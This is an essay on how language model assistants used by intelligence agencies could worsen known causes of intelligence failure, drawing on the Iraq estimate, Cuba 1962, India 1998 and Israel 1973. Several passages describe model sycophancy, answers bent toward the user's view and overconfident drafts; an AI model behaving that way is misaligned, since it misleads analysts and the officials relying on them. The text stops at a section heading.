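# Language model assistants and the known causes of intelligence failure

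## How intelligence analysis works, how it fails, and where language models now enter it

Intelligence analysis turns information about foreign governments, armies and armed groups into judgments that a president, a minister or a commander can use. Much of the information is secret and nearly all of it is incomplete. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on another country's policy debates or watch its missile systems in person, so they rely on others to observe and to interpret what they observe.

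Some of the resulting judgments turn out badly wrong, and governments then appoint inquiries to find out why. The inquiries keep finding much the same few causes. Agencies have now begun giving their analysts assistants, which are large language models that work in conversation or inside an analyst's software to search, summarise, draft or criticise. Two of the assistants' own weaknesses, agreeing with the user and sounding surer than the evidence allows, resemble causes the inquiries have already found. Whether these weaknesses make the old failures more likely depends a good deal on where in the process an assistant is used.

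### One question, from collection to decision

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their coordinated written judgment on a major question. They judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could build a device by the end of the decade, and that it had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them. They also judged that Iraq was producing chemical weapons again, probably held up to 500 metric tons of them, and was developing drones, probably to deliver biological agents. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no evidence of any attempt to rebuild a nuclear capability after 1991, no biological stockpiles or mobile plants, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no credible sign of renewed chemical production. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, compared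 the estimate with these findings in its *Case Study* and concluded that the agencies had got almost nothing right except that Iraq had missiles with ranges beyond United Nations limits.

The question behind the estimate was whether Iraq still had such weapons or was rebuilding them. It went through the steps that US agencies call the intelligence cycle. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) lists these as collection, processing, analysis and dissemination.

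Intelligence work starts with collection, in which officers recruit informants, satellites photograph sites, and listening stations intercept messages. Somebody has to decide what to look for, so an assumption can get in before any analyst has read a report, as happened with Iraq. *Collection and Analysis on Iraq* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former senior intelligence officers working under contract, found that collectors looked for details of weapons programmes they assumed existed. Nobody directed them to test whether the programmes were still running. A planning document from about the time of the estimate listed at length what the agencies did not know about the programmes, but these gaps did not lead them to doubt that the programmes existed. Until late 2002, the weapons programmes of North Korea and Iran also ranked above Iraq's as collection priorities, and technical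 collection inside Iraq concentrated on air defences in the south, in support of US military operations.

Processing turns raw intelligence into reports that an analyst can read and search, and poor labeling at this stage can mislead the analyst. Kerr and colleagues found that clandestine reports too often described the same source in different ways, so analysts believed they had more corroboration, from more people, than they did. Circular reporting causes a similar error when one source's claim reaches analysts by several routes and they count it as several sources.

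Analysts then have to interpret the intelligence. They had little reliable data on Iraq, so they began from its history of using and hiding weapons of mass destruction and supposed that it probably still had some. The WMD Commission thought this was a reasonable hypothesis that hardened over time into a presumption. Analysts also have to guess at motives. The agencies could not explain why Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors if, as he claimed, he had no banned stockpiles. Such gaps invite mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a foreign leader or organisation reasons and values things as the analyst would. Analysts rarely start from raw reports alone. They draw on their office's earlier assessments, which can lead to layering, or building new judgments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. Kerr and colleagues found this in the work on Iraq, where heavily qualified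 judgments became accepted as fact because no one re-examined the underlying assumptions.

On a major question, the agencies next have to agree on a text. According to Kerr and colleagues, this stage usually doesn't bring in new evidence or perspectives, because the people who draft an NIE are usually the analysts whose earlier work it draws on, and they mainly compile old judgments and debate points of disagreement. The Iraq estimate had three drafters, each responsible for separate sections, and they had three weeks because Congress was about to debate the war. At this stage, analysts and agencies face consensus pressure, the incentives and habits that push them toward a shared view and discourage dissent.

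The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates intelligence estimates, is short of staff again. Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reports that the CIA is reluctant to lend the council staff, and that relations between the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence are bad enough to disrupt the strategic analysis that goes to the White House and Congress.

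The last step is the briefing. The President's Daily Brief consists of short articles under headlines, and the WMD Commission complained that the articles left little room for doubt and the headlines left none. A series of articles on one subject could also look like growing confirmation even when they all came from the same source. Kerr and colleagues also thought that frequent personal contact with senior officials, without the caveats of a written product, probably made the conclusions seem more certain than the facts justified.

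Politicization means skewing intelligence judgments, deliberately or not, toward what policymakers are thought to want. It can affect which questions collectors pursue as easily as how a briefing is worded. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the pre-war assessments on Iraq, while the inquiry by Kerr and colleagues left open whether the climate of expectation had contributed.

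### What counts as an intelligence failure

In this report, an intelligence failure is a serious misjudgment or missed warning that stems from how agencies collected, analysed or communicated intelligence. A leader who disregards sound intelligence makes a different kind of mistake. Agencies can also be wrong without having failed in this sense. According to the WMD Commission, only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy chemical and biological stocks. The commissioners blamed the agencies for not testing weak evidence and not telling policymakers how thin it was, but not for failing to learn what so few people knew.

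While some intelligence analysts were getting Iraq's weapons wrong, others were writing about how the war would develop, how the country's ethnic and tribal factions would react, and what would follow Saddam Hussein's fall. Kerr and colleagues judged this other work largely accurate. Officials deferred to the agencies on weapons but paid little attention to their projections for post-war Iraq, which had little or no effect on policy.

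Long before Iraq, the political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the major failures in attack warning, strategic planning, and judging how a war is going come primarily from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He considered analysts missing the relevant data a lesser problem. He also held that some failure is inevitable, because evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow each disaster fade. The usual remedies, including worst-case analysis and appointing a devil's advocate, either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

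A footnote in Betts's article gives an example of this kind of trap. In 1973 the Israeli command rated an Arab attack more probable in May than in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May. He complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, so when he was right in October he could not persuade his colleagues. It's hard to think of an analytic method that would have helped him. Warnings have a second problem, which Betts takes from the historian Avi Shlaim. If analysts predict an attack and the attacker calls it off because surprise is lost, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm.

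Betts's argument holds for Iraq, except for his account of where the blame lies on the weapons question. That error began with collectors and analysts, and leaders accepted it from them. His argument fits the post-war question very well. He would also have objected to the definition above, since he thought analysis and decision interact so closely that intelligence failure is "inseparable from policy failure". That is a fair account of how governments work, but the narrower definition is more useful for judging assistants because, so far, they are used mostly for analysis rather than decisions. If Betts is even roughly right, a flawless assistant would still fail to prevent many disasters, so it would be silly to condemn an assistant merely because failures continue.

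### The standards US analysts work under

The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, traces the present US rules to the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. In that law, Congress told the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, to put someone in charge of the integrity of finished analysis. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007; its main revision is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015).

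The directive sets five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine further "tradecraft" standards. Under these, analysts have to:

- describe the quality and credibility of their sources
- explain the uncertainty in their major judgments
- keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgments
- consider alternative explanations
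- show why the matter is relevant to the reader
- argue clearly and logically
- say whether a judgment has changed since the last product
- judge accurately
- use visual material where it helps

Many of these standards look like responses to the failures of the Iraq estimate. Analysts must explicitly state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is false. Earlier judgments should not unduly constrain new ones. Agencies must tell the customer when their judgments differ significantly. The standards also set a fixed vocabulary for probability, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Each agency has to review its own products against the standards and train its analysts in them every year, and an ombuds takes complaints about bias or politicization.

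Directive 203 addresses human analysts and doesn't mention AI. ODNI's separate directive on AI, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, refers analytic bias back to Directive 203 and its guidance. The safeguard against a biased summary or an overconfident draft from a machine is therefore mostly the one that already existed for people. That may be adequate, since a bad judgment is equally bad whoever drafted it. But some of the standards rely on an analyst knowing the reasoning behind a sentence, and an analyst who has accepted a fluent draft may not know it.

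### What a language model is, and what agencies do with one

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train on an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next fragment of text. It produces prose by repeating this prediction. A model with only this training continues documents rather than answering questions, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the first model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The method works well, but the ratings reflect what people liked when they read an answer. People like accuracy, and they also like confidence, polish and hearing that they were right. This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's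 view at the expense of accuracy.

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) argues that generative AI is the first "cognitive technology" among the many tools agencies have adopted over the decades. The distinction seems right, at least for the uses the CIA has in mind, because an assistant can find a report, as a search engine does, and also write the sentence about what it means.

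The fullest public account of those plans came on 9 April 2026, when the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke at a conference on AI and intelligence. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that the agency intends to put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, where they would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against tradecraft standards and flag trends for people to review. Ellis said the coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking. But key judgments are the short conclusions at the front of an assessment, often the only part a busy official reads, and a good share of the thinking lies in choosing how sure they sound and what they leave out. Checking drafts against standards is a more modest job, but software can confirm that a draft mentions an alternative hypothesis much more readily than it can confirm that anyone took the alternative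 seriously.

These coworkers were still only planned when Ellis spoke. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA intended to have them on all of its analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expected officers to be managing whole teams of AI agents within a decade. He also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate the report, while Semafor reports that no human was involved. The difference matters because an analyst who prompts, corrects and signs a draft is a safeguard that a fully automated report lacks.

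The CIA's OSIRIS system already uses language models to summarise large volumes of public material and lets analysts put questions to a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. The same article says that public sources, satellite imagery and intercepts suit AI because the data are plentiful, and that rigorous analysis is harder to speed up. The National Security Agency, which handles intercepts, wants similar help. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster".

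Evidence from Britain is more limited. Semafor reports that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was using AI by 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the campaign group Privacy International, finds it likely that the British agencies use AI to summarise, translate and pick out key information, but bases this partly on what other countries do and what the tools can do.

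Officials insist that people will stay in charge. In a speech on 30 June 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that "only people can decide which is the right way to go" and that the agency would take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course as it went (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some inside the profession want to go much further than giving analysts an assistant. Grunspan and colleagues, two of them CIA strategists and one a retired officer, writing in their own names, propose replacing the step-by-step cycle with teams of people and AI systems that collect, analyse and disseminate at the same time. This could be much faster, but the handoffs between the old steps also let a second person check the work. On Iraq those checks were too weak, which is a reason not to have fewer of them.

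### When an assistant makes a cause worse

None of this shows that assistants do harm. Human analysts produced the Iraq estimate without a language model, so an assistant that shares a human weakness may change nothing, or may even improve the analysis if its weakness is milder. An assistant amplifies a cause of failure if it makes the error more frequent, larger or harder to notice than it would be if the same analyst worked alone.

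An analyst might count one informant as several. This error becomes more frequent if an assistant's summaries omit the source descriptions that would have revealed the duplication. It becomes larger if the analyst, who would have moved from "likely" to "very likely" without the assistant, instead moves to "almost certain". It becomes harder to notice if the draft reads so smoothly that a reviewer sees no reason to check the original reports.

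An assistant can make an analyst more accurate and still increase the number of errors that reach the decision-maker, if reviewers catch fewer of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst working alone makes ten serious errors in a hundred assessments and reviewers catch five, so five reach the decision-maker. With an assistant, the analyst makes eight, but reviewers catch only two because the errors are better written, so six reach the decision-maker.

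## Assuming that an adversary reasons as the analyst does

An analyst may know how many ships a foreign government has sent to a port but have no report on why it sent them, which is what the policymaker wants to know. The analyst then asks what a government in that position would sensibly be trying to do, and usually answers with what would be sensible in the analyst's own country. This guess is sometimes good, but if the assessment states it as a fact about the foreign government, without labeling it as the analyst's guess, the next reader cannot distinguish it from reported information.

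The standard account of this error, known as mirror-imaging, is by Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who wrote articles for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects these articles, and its chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* gives an example from 1977. US agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa, but many officers dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy against which it could usefully drop a nuclear bomb. Heuer replies that the American view of another country's interests is usually irrelevant. He concedes that analysts who can't find out what the other side thinks may have nothing better than mirror-imaging, but says they should never put much confidence in the result.

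### Cuba, September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba. On 19 September, in a special estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the US agencies judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government against an American attempt to overthrow it. They saw a considerable military advantage for Moscow in sending medium-range nuclear missiles, but they thought the step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and far riskier than anything the Soviet leaders had yet tried. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

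John McCone, the CIA's director, had disagreed with the estimate. He thought the Soviets might take an unexpected risk, because an offensive base in Cuba would give them something to trade in every other dispute. His comments are in the State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, whose heading seems to reverse the sender and recipient.

Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible for the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), published in the CIA's secret in-house journal. He insisted that his analysts had weighed the little evidence they had with open minds. The CIA's inspector general reviewed more than a thousand reports from observers and found eight that could be linked to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of these should have caught anyone's attention, but none of those had arrived by 19 September.

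Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from what they knew. Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier crises, and Americans were furious about a communist Cuba. The analysts assumed that the Soviets were aware of that fury and concluded that they surely would not run such a risk, least of all in Cuba. Kent summarized the error as "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

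Kent was enraged when some critics told him that his analysts should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes. He compared them to someone telling a pastry cook about a useful thing called wheat flour. He wrote that seeing the world as the other man sees it was the first rule of the trade, and the agencies hired country experts for that purpose.

Smith (2007) re-examined this defence in *The Perils of Analysis*, published in the same CIA journal, and found that the rule had not been enough. Kent's imagined Soviet leader was "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. Smith's criticism is strongest on the third step of the reasoning. Nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone wrote down or checked the assumption that "the Soviets know how angry we are".

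Still, the estimate is a less clear case of mirror-imaging than its reputation suggests. The analysts were roughly right about Khrushchev's motive. Smith, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, reports that Khrushchev was very worried about an American invasion of Cuba and that the missiles' strategic value was probably secondary. But the analysts missed his belief that the missiles, once ready to fire, would stop the United States from attacking even after it found them. They based their view of Soviet caution on the Soviet record, as a good specialist would, so knowing more about Russia might have made them more confident in the wrong answer.

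Kent thought the analysts were vindicated "in a way" when Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, because they had read the American mood correctly and he had misread it. But they had been asked what Khrushchev would do, and that depended on how he read the American mood, even if he read it wrongly.

### India, May 1998

On 11 May 1998 India began a series of nuclear tests that US intelligence agencies had not predicted. The governing party, the Hindu nationalist BJP, had taken office in March on a public manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", as *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) recounted for Congress.

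The CIA's director gave a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, ten days to establish what had gone wrong. The report stayed secret, but Jeremiah took questions on 2 June, and the Federation of American Scientists keeps the transcript (FAS 1998). He said that both officials and analysts had assumed that the BJP "would behave as we behave". They took its manifesto for the kind of campaign promise that a Western politician drops on discovering how hard the job is. They also couldn't see why any government would test if it would lose economic benefits by doing so. The BJP was "dead serious", and it was in a hurry because its previous government had lasted only 13 days.

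A week later, India's envoy Jaswant Singh gave reasons that had nothing to do with trade. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Deputy Chairman of India's Planning Commission* (1998) lists five, including the nuclear weapons in neighbouring countries, the spread of missiles in the region and a global nuclear order that left India out. A government's public justification doesn't prove its motives, but these reasons concern security and standing, and an analyst focused on the cost of sanctions could easily overlook them.

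Mirror-imaging only partly explains the surprise. India hid its preparations from satellites, and it may have learned how from an American protest over an earlier planned test, in 1995. Indian leaders had also told American visitors that they would do nothing hasty. In an oral history kept by the archive ADST, an American diplomat recalled receiving "what we took to be expressions of assurances" and conceded that the two sides had meant different things. The agencies had one analyst regularly assigned to the task. When a reporter asked Jeremiah how much of this was an American failure and how much was an Indian success at keeping a secret, he answered, "About equal." He also doubted that better intelligence would have prevented the tests.

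The assumption made the other evidence look unimportant to analysts. *Keeping an Open Mind* cites a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five surprise attacks that intelligence services failed to foresee. Whenever reports of preparations conflicted with a broad assumption about what the enemy wanted, analysts kept the assumption, and nobody re-examined it as the reports accumulated. After the Indian tests, Jeremiah had ten analysts study the material for about five days, and in hindsight they could piece together signs that something was coming.

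### Why knowing about the error does not prevent it

Kent taught the rule, but his office still broke it. The agencies missed India's first nuclear test in 1974 and were caught out again in 1998. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* describes the official explanations of the two failures as "strikingly similar".

Heuer had a general explanation for this kind of relapse. In a chapter that the CIA (1999) published on its website, he compared cognitive biases to optical illusions, which look just as convincing after someone has explained the trick. He separated these biases from cultural ones, so the comparison doesn't strictly cover mirror-imaging, but it does fit how the error feels to the person making it. The analyst in 1998 thought that no sensible government would invite sanctions, and took this for a judgment about India without noticing the American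 reasoning behind it.

Most proposed remedies therefore bring in outsiders. Heuer described one CIA office that sent each research paper to three analysts from other branches who did not know the subject, because such reviewers found it easier to spot hidden assumptions. Jeremiah wanted the agencies to consult outside experts whenever a country went through a major change, including people who had lived there for years and, for India, Indians. An assistant might fill this role because it has processed far more foreign writing than any analyst could read, but it is less clear whether it would bring an outsider's perspective.

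### Whose values the models reproduce

Researchers have mostly studied this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about family, religion, authority and similar subjects. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study that compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with national survey data and found that the models' answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

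Models from elsewhere give much the same result. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) placed ten models on a two-dimensional map of national values, and all ten fell in the half where people put self-expression ahead of material security. Three Qwen2.5 models, built in China and trained heavily on Chinese text, were well inside that half. AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, did not move toward Arab values. The paper sensibly cautions that the skew may partly reflect the questionnaire, because the method asks each model ten survey questions in English and reduces the answers to two dimensions. Ten English questions would also be weak evidence for trusting or distrusting a model on the Chinese leadership.

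In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) used requests for advice instead of a questionnaire. The study asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a quarrel with parents over a career. The prompts covered ten countries and seven languages, and some ended with a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). The study compared these scores with survey answers from the same countries, converted to the same scale.

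On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the local surveys. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. By model, it was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and about half that for Gemini. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than Japanese people's own answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes of Japan in the training text. Another possible explanation is that the models gave everyone much the same advice, which would be too individualist for Nigeria but not individualist enough for Japan, because Japan has the most individualist survey score of the ten countries.

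The sizes of these gaps are somewhat uncertain, because the two scoring models agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575) and the survey measure for the arranged-marriage dilemma was what people think of divorce. Comparing two versions of the same prompt is safer, because any fault in the survey measure affects both. When the prompt named the country, switching from English to the local language had only small effects on a five-point scale. It made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more so, and it made no significant difference to GPT-5.4's. Naming the country had a considerably larger effect, shifting all three models' advice toward the group. An analyst who wants the Indian view would probably do better to name India in the prompt than to ask in Hindi.

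A larger problem in applying these studies to intelligence work is that they measure what a model recommends or professes, while an analyst wants to know what somebody else will do. A model can advise a woman in Lagos to pursue her career and still predict correctly that her family will object. The skew is a reason to check the model's predictions about Nigeria, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

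### Models in the role of foreign governments

Crisis simulations come closer to the analyst's question. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four exercises that instructors had written for students at US universities. The exercises covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students had played one government or organisation, choosing an economic, a security and a political action from short menus. The researchers gave the same briefings and menus to six models, five American or European and one Chinese (Qwen 3.5-Plus).

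In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. By then the models were no better than chance at guessing what the students would do, since each menu had three to six options and a random choice would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time.

This is less serious than it sounds. The students heard and discussed the first-round results before they chose again, whereas the published prompt asked the model for both rounds in one answer, so the model was continuing a different game. The prompt also had a single model decide for every government at once, which is close to mirror-imaging by design. The students are also a weak standard, because matching Americans who are playing the role of China is no evidence of understanding China.

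The models' explanations are more informative. Solopova and colleagues had another model sort them by type of argument, and the most common type, at 34% to 38% for every model, was strategic stability and de-escalation. The researchers conclude that the models seldom reason in openly adversarial terms and may represent power-centred thinking poorly. But the stability category covers deterrence as well as restraint, so it may include some tougher reasoning. All six models also picked significantly more severe actions in the second round, so their choices were less gentle than their language. Qwen, a Chinese model, was one of the two whose explanations leaned most toward cooperation. Its first-round choices were also among the least like the students', but so were those of Grok, an American model, and one Chinese model isn't enough to show how being built in China affects a model.

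An assistant with this habit would be a poor guide to Khrushchev in 1962. It would tend to describe him as a leader who wants stability and worries about risk, which is roughly how Kent's office saw him.

This habit may come more from the exercise of playing an adversary than from the models themselves. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, in a crisis with echoes of the Cold War. They showed plenty of adversarial reasoning, including bluffs and guesses about what the opponent believed. But each model played both sides, and its own tendencies shaped its behaviour more than the side it was on or the Cold War setting did. This should worry analysts, because if it holds for real countries, an assistant asked to answer as the Kremlin will give an answer that mostly reflects its own tendencies.

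This may not hold for real countries, since Alpha and Beta were invented and a model has read far more about Russia. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of seven models on 400 scenarios in which the assigned country affected behavior, with models acting most aggressively when they played the United States. Behavior also varied by model, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, escalating far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two analysts using different models could therefore get different simulated adversaries, and neither result would show which one resembles the real government.

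### The CIA's virtual leaders

The CIA has already built a tool for this purpose. According to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, it lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Nover, writing for GZERO Media the same month, quotes the agency's chief technology officer praising how cheaply and quickly the CIA deployed it. It is harder to establish whether the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would.

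Kent recalled a similar failure, in which one intelligence service set up a team to play the Kremlin and staffed it partly with former Communists. They soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" that no Soviet leader would have considered. They knew the doctrine thoroughly but couldn't predict from it what the particular men in charge would do. A chatbot built from a leader's speeches could make the same mistake in more fluent prose.

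The nearest thing to a test against real behaviour comes from domestic politics. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm and Chen, 2025) gave language models access to the tweets of individual members of Congress, had them write new tweets in each member's voice, and used these to predict how members would vote and who might break with their party. This is the right kind of test because the votes are on record, but it is also about as easy as such a test can be. Members of Congress explain themselves in public every day, and many of their votes can be predicted from party alone. The planners of India's 1998 nuclear tests told almost nobody, and Jeremiah thought that even some of India's leaders had not known. A virtual prime minister built from India's public statements in April 1998 would have drawn on both the manifesto and the soothing assurances, and might well have repeated the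 assurances.

Testing current models on past cases can't settle the matter either, because their training data includes how Cuba and India turned out. Researchers would have to record a virtual leader's decisions before the real leader decides, and do so often enough to compare its accuracy with a human specialist's.

### What an assistant replaces

The case for assistants is stronger than these results suggest. Analysts mirror-image when they lack information about an adversary's motives, and much of that information is in foreign newspapers, party documents and speeches that nobody has time to read. Jeremiah complained that the agencies collected far more than they could examine. He also recalled how hard it had been to find anyone with a background in Somalia when the United States became involved there. An assistant that reads the Hindi or Somali press in bulk can show local reasons to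 an analyst who would otherwise have made some up. This wouldn't have helped much with Cuba, where there was little to find. In 1998 the most important document was already public, but with one analyst on the task, more reading would still have been useful.

An assistant can also argue from premises that the analyst doesn't share. Suppose that an analyst in April 1998 had asked for the best case for India's new government to test nuclear weapons within weeks of taking office. Even a mediocre answer would have mentioned the neighbours, national pride and a coalition that might not last, and that could have been enough to weaken the assumption that no sensible government would do it. Such an answer can be useful without predicting anything. However, Heuer thought that role-playing works because the analyst acts out the part with other people, and he didn't expect an analyst to manage it alone.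 If he was right, the analyst should play the foreign leader, and the assistant is more useful playing the other participants.

The value of a model's answer depends largely on what the analyst would have done without it. A specialist who reads Hindi and has lived in Delhi has little use for a model's average opinion and will probably notice when it sounds wrong. A generalist who took over the India desk last week would otherwise have guessed from an American point of view, and a model with a Western skew may be no worse than that. It could easily be better, since its answers at least vary with the country named. The studies described here compare models with local populations, with students or with one another, but the most important comparison for an agency is with that generalist.

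The skew does harm when the assistant replaces someone who knew better. An agency under pressure to save money could decide that a desk with a good assistant doesn't need a regional specialist, or an analyst could ask the software instead of calling the outside expert whom Jeremiah wanted consulted. *Language Machines* (Barnes, 2026), a review essay by a retired CIA officer, argues that bias is also "a thousand times harder to spot" in a model's prose than in a human author's, because there is no author whose motives an analyst can question. Barnes would let analysts use models to challenge assumptions but never to write final estimates. The figure is rhetoric, and the essay offers no measurements. But the worry about authorship is sound, because analysts can't state an assumption they picked up from a summary without noticing.

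The summary could mislead the analyst even if it were accurate. In the spring of 1998 a respected scholar wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear", as Best notes in a footnote. An assistant that faithfully summarised Western expert opinion that April could have led the analyst to the same mistake and cited a source for it.

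## Early hypotheses that harden, and assistants that agree with them

Reports of purchases, staff transfers and new buildings mean little until analysts have a hypothesis that might explain them. The hypothesis becomes dangerous when analysts start using it to decide what each new report means, because almost any report can then seem to support it. American analysts made this mistake over a shipment of metal tubes bound for Iraq. By the official account, Israeli analysts had made it in 1973. Analysts today can also discuss a hypothesis with an assistant, and assistants tend to agree with their users.

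### The aluminum tubes

The presumption about Iraq's nuclear programme began as a lesson from an earlier mistake. In November 1990 the US agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer and had hidden a sophisticated programme. Even so, they remained cautious for a decade about concluding that Iraq was rebuilding it. According to the WMD Commission, they assessed in December 2000 that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps toward doing so.

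In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, and obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were probably rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the form used in bombs. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be bodies for Iraq's 81-millimetre rockets. Everyone agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency treated that possibility as evidence that Iraq was building centrifuges.

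The Department of Energy was right. The tubes were made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The department had published the rocket's dimensions in August 2001. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, judged that the tubes would make poor rockets, and this made the CIA more confident. The center's two main rocket analysts later said they hadn't known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket.

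Evidence supports a theory only to the extent that it is more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but it would have said so even if it was hiding a centrifuge programme, so the statement should have changed nobody's mind much. The CIA and the Army center called it a cover story, and the Commission found that such contrary information ended up counting in favour of the centrifuge theory. The estimate also treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of high priority, although an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a less exacting version. The tubes' exact match with the rockets was better evidence, because it was expected if the tubes were for rockets and an odd coincidence if they were not, but analysts effectively set it aside.

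The presumption also stopped the CIA from looking further. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications to compare with the tubes. In early September 2002, a month before the estimate, the agency refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

Doubting the rocket explanation was understandable. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's rocket programme had previously used lower-quality tubes, and it attributed the strict new specifications largely to bureaucracy and engineers' fear of their superiors. Most analysts in Washington could not have guessed that, but they could have noticed that they no longer knew what evidence would prove them wrong.

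### The Israeli "conception" of 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together, and Israel had not called up its reserves in time. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), gave three reasons why those responsible for evaluating intelligence had failed. One was their "obdurate adherence" to two assumptions known as "the conception". The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

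Each part of the conception was plausible, but together they gave analysts a reason to dismiss almost any warning. Anyone who accepted both could discount Syrian preparations because of a fact about Egyptian aircraft. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports, from the Agranat Commission's declassified records, that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning, just before the war, that Syria would attack. The Commission found that the conception had in practice become obsolete by then.

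The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* rejects this account, arguing that documents from the time contradict it and that the Commission wanted a respectable reason to blame the intelligence officers. It adds that one commissioner, Yigael Yadin, had asked confidants of the prime minister, Golda Meir, about a cabinet post hours before he agreed to serve on the Commission. That is a good reason to read the report with suspicion, but the report could still be right about the analysts even if the inquiry was biased.

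Israel's leaders were less complacent than the word "conception" suggests. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes reports from the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, in November 1972 that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December and then prepare for something bigger. Meir took the reports seriously enough to call in her defence minister and chief of staff. December passed without a war. Each alarm that passed without a war must have seemed to confirm the conception, although one would also expect this if Sadat meant to attack but wasn't ready.

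### Why models learn to agree

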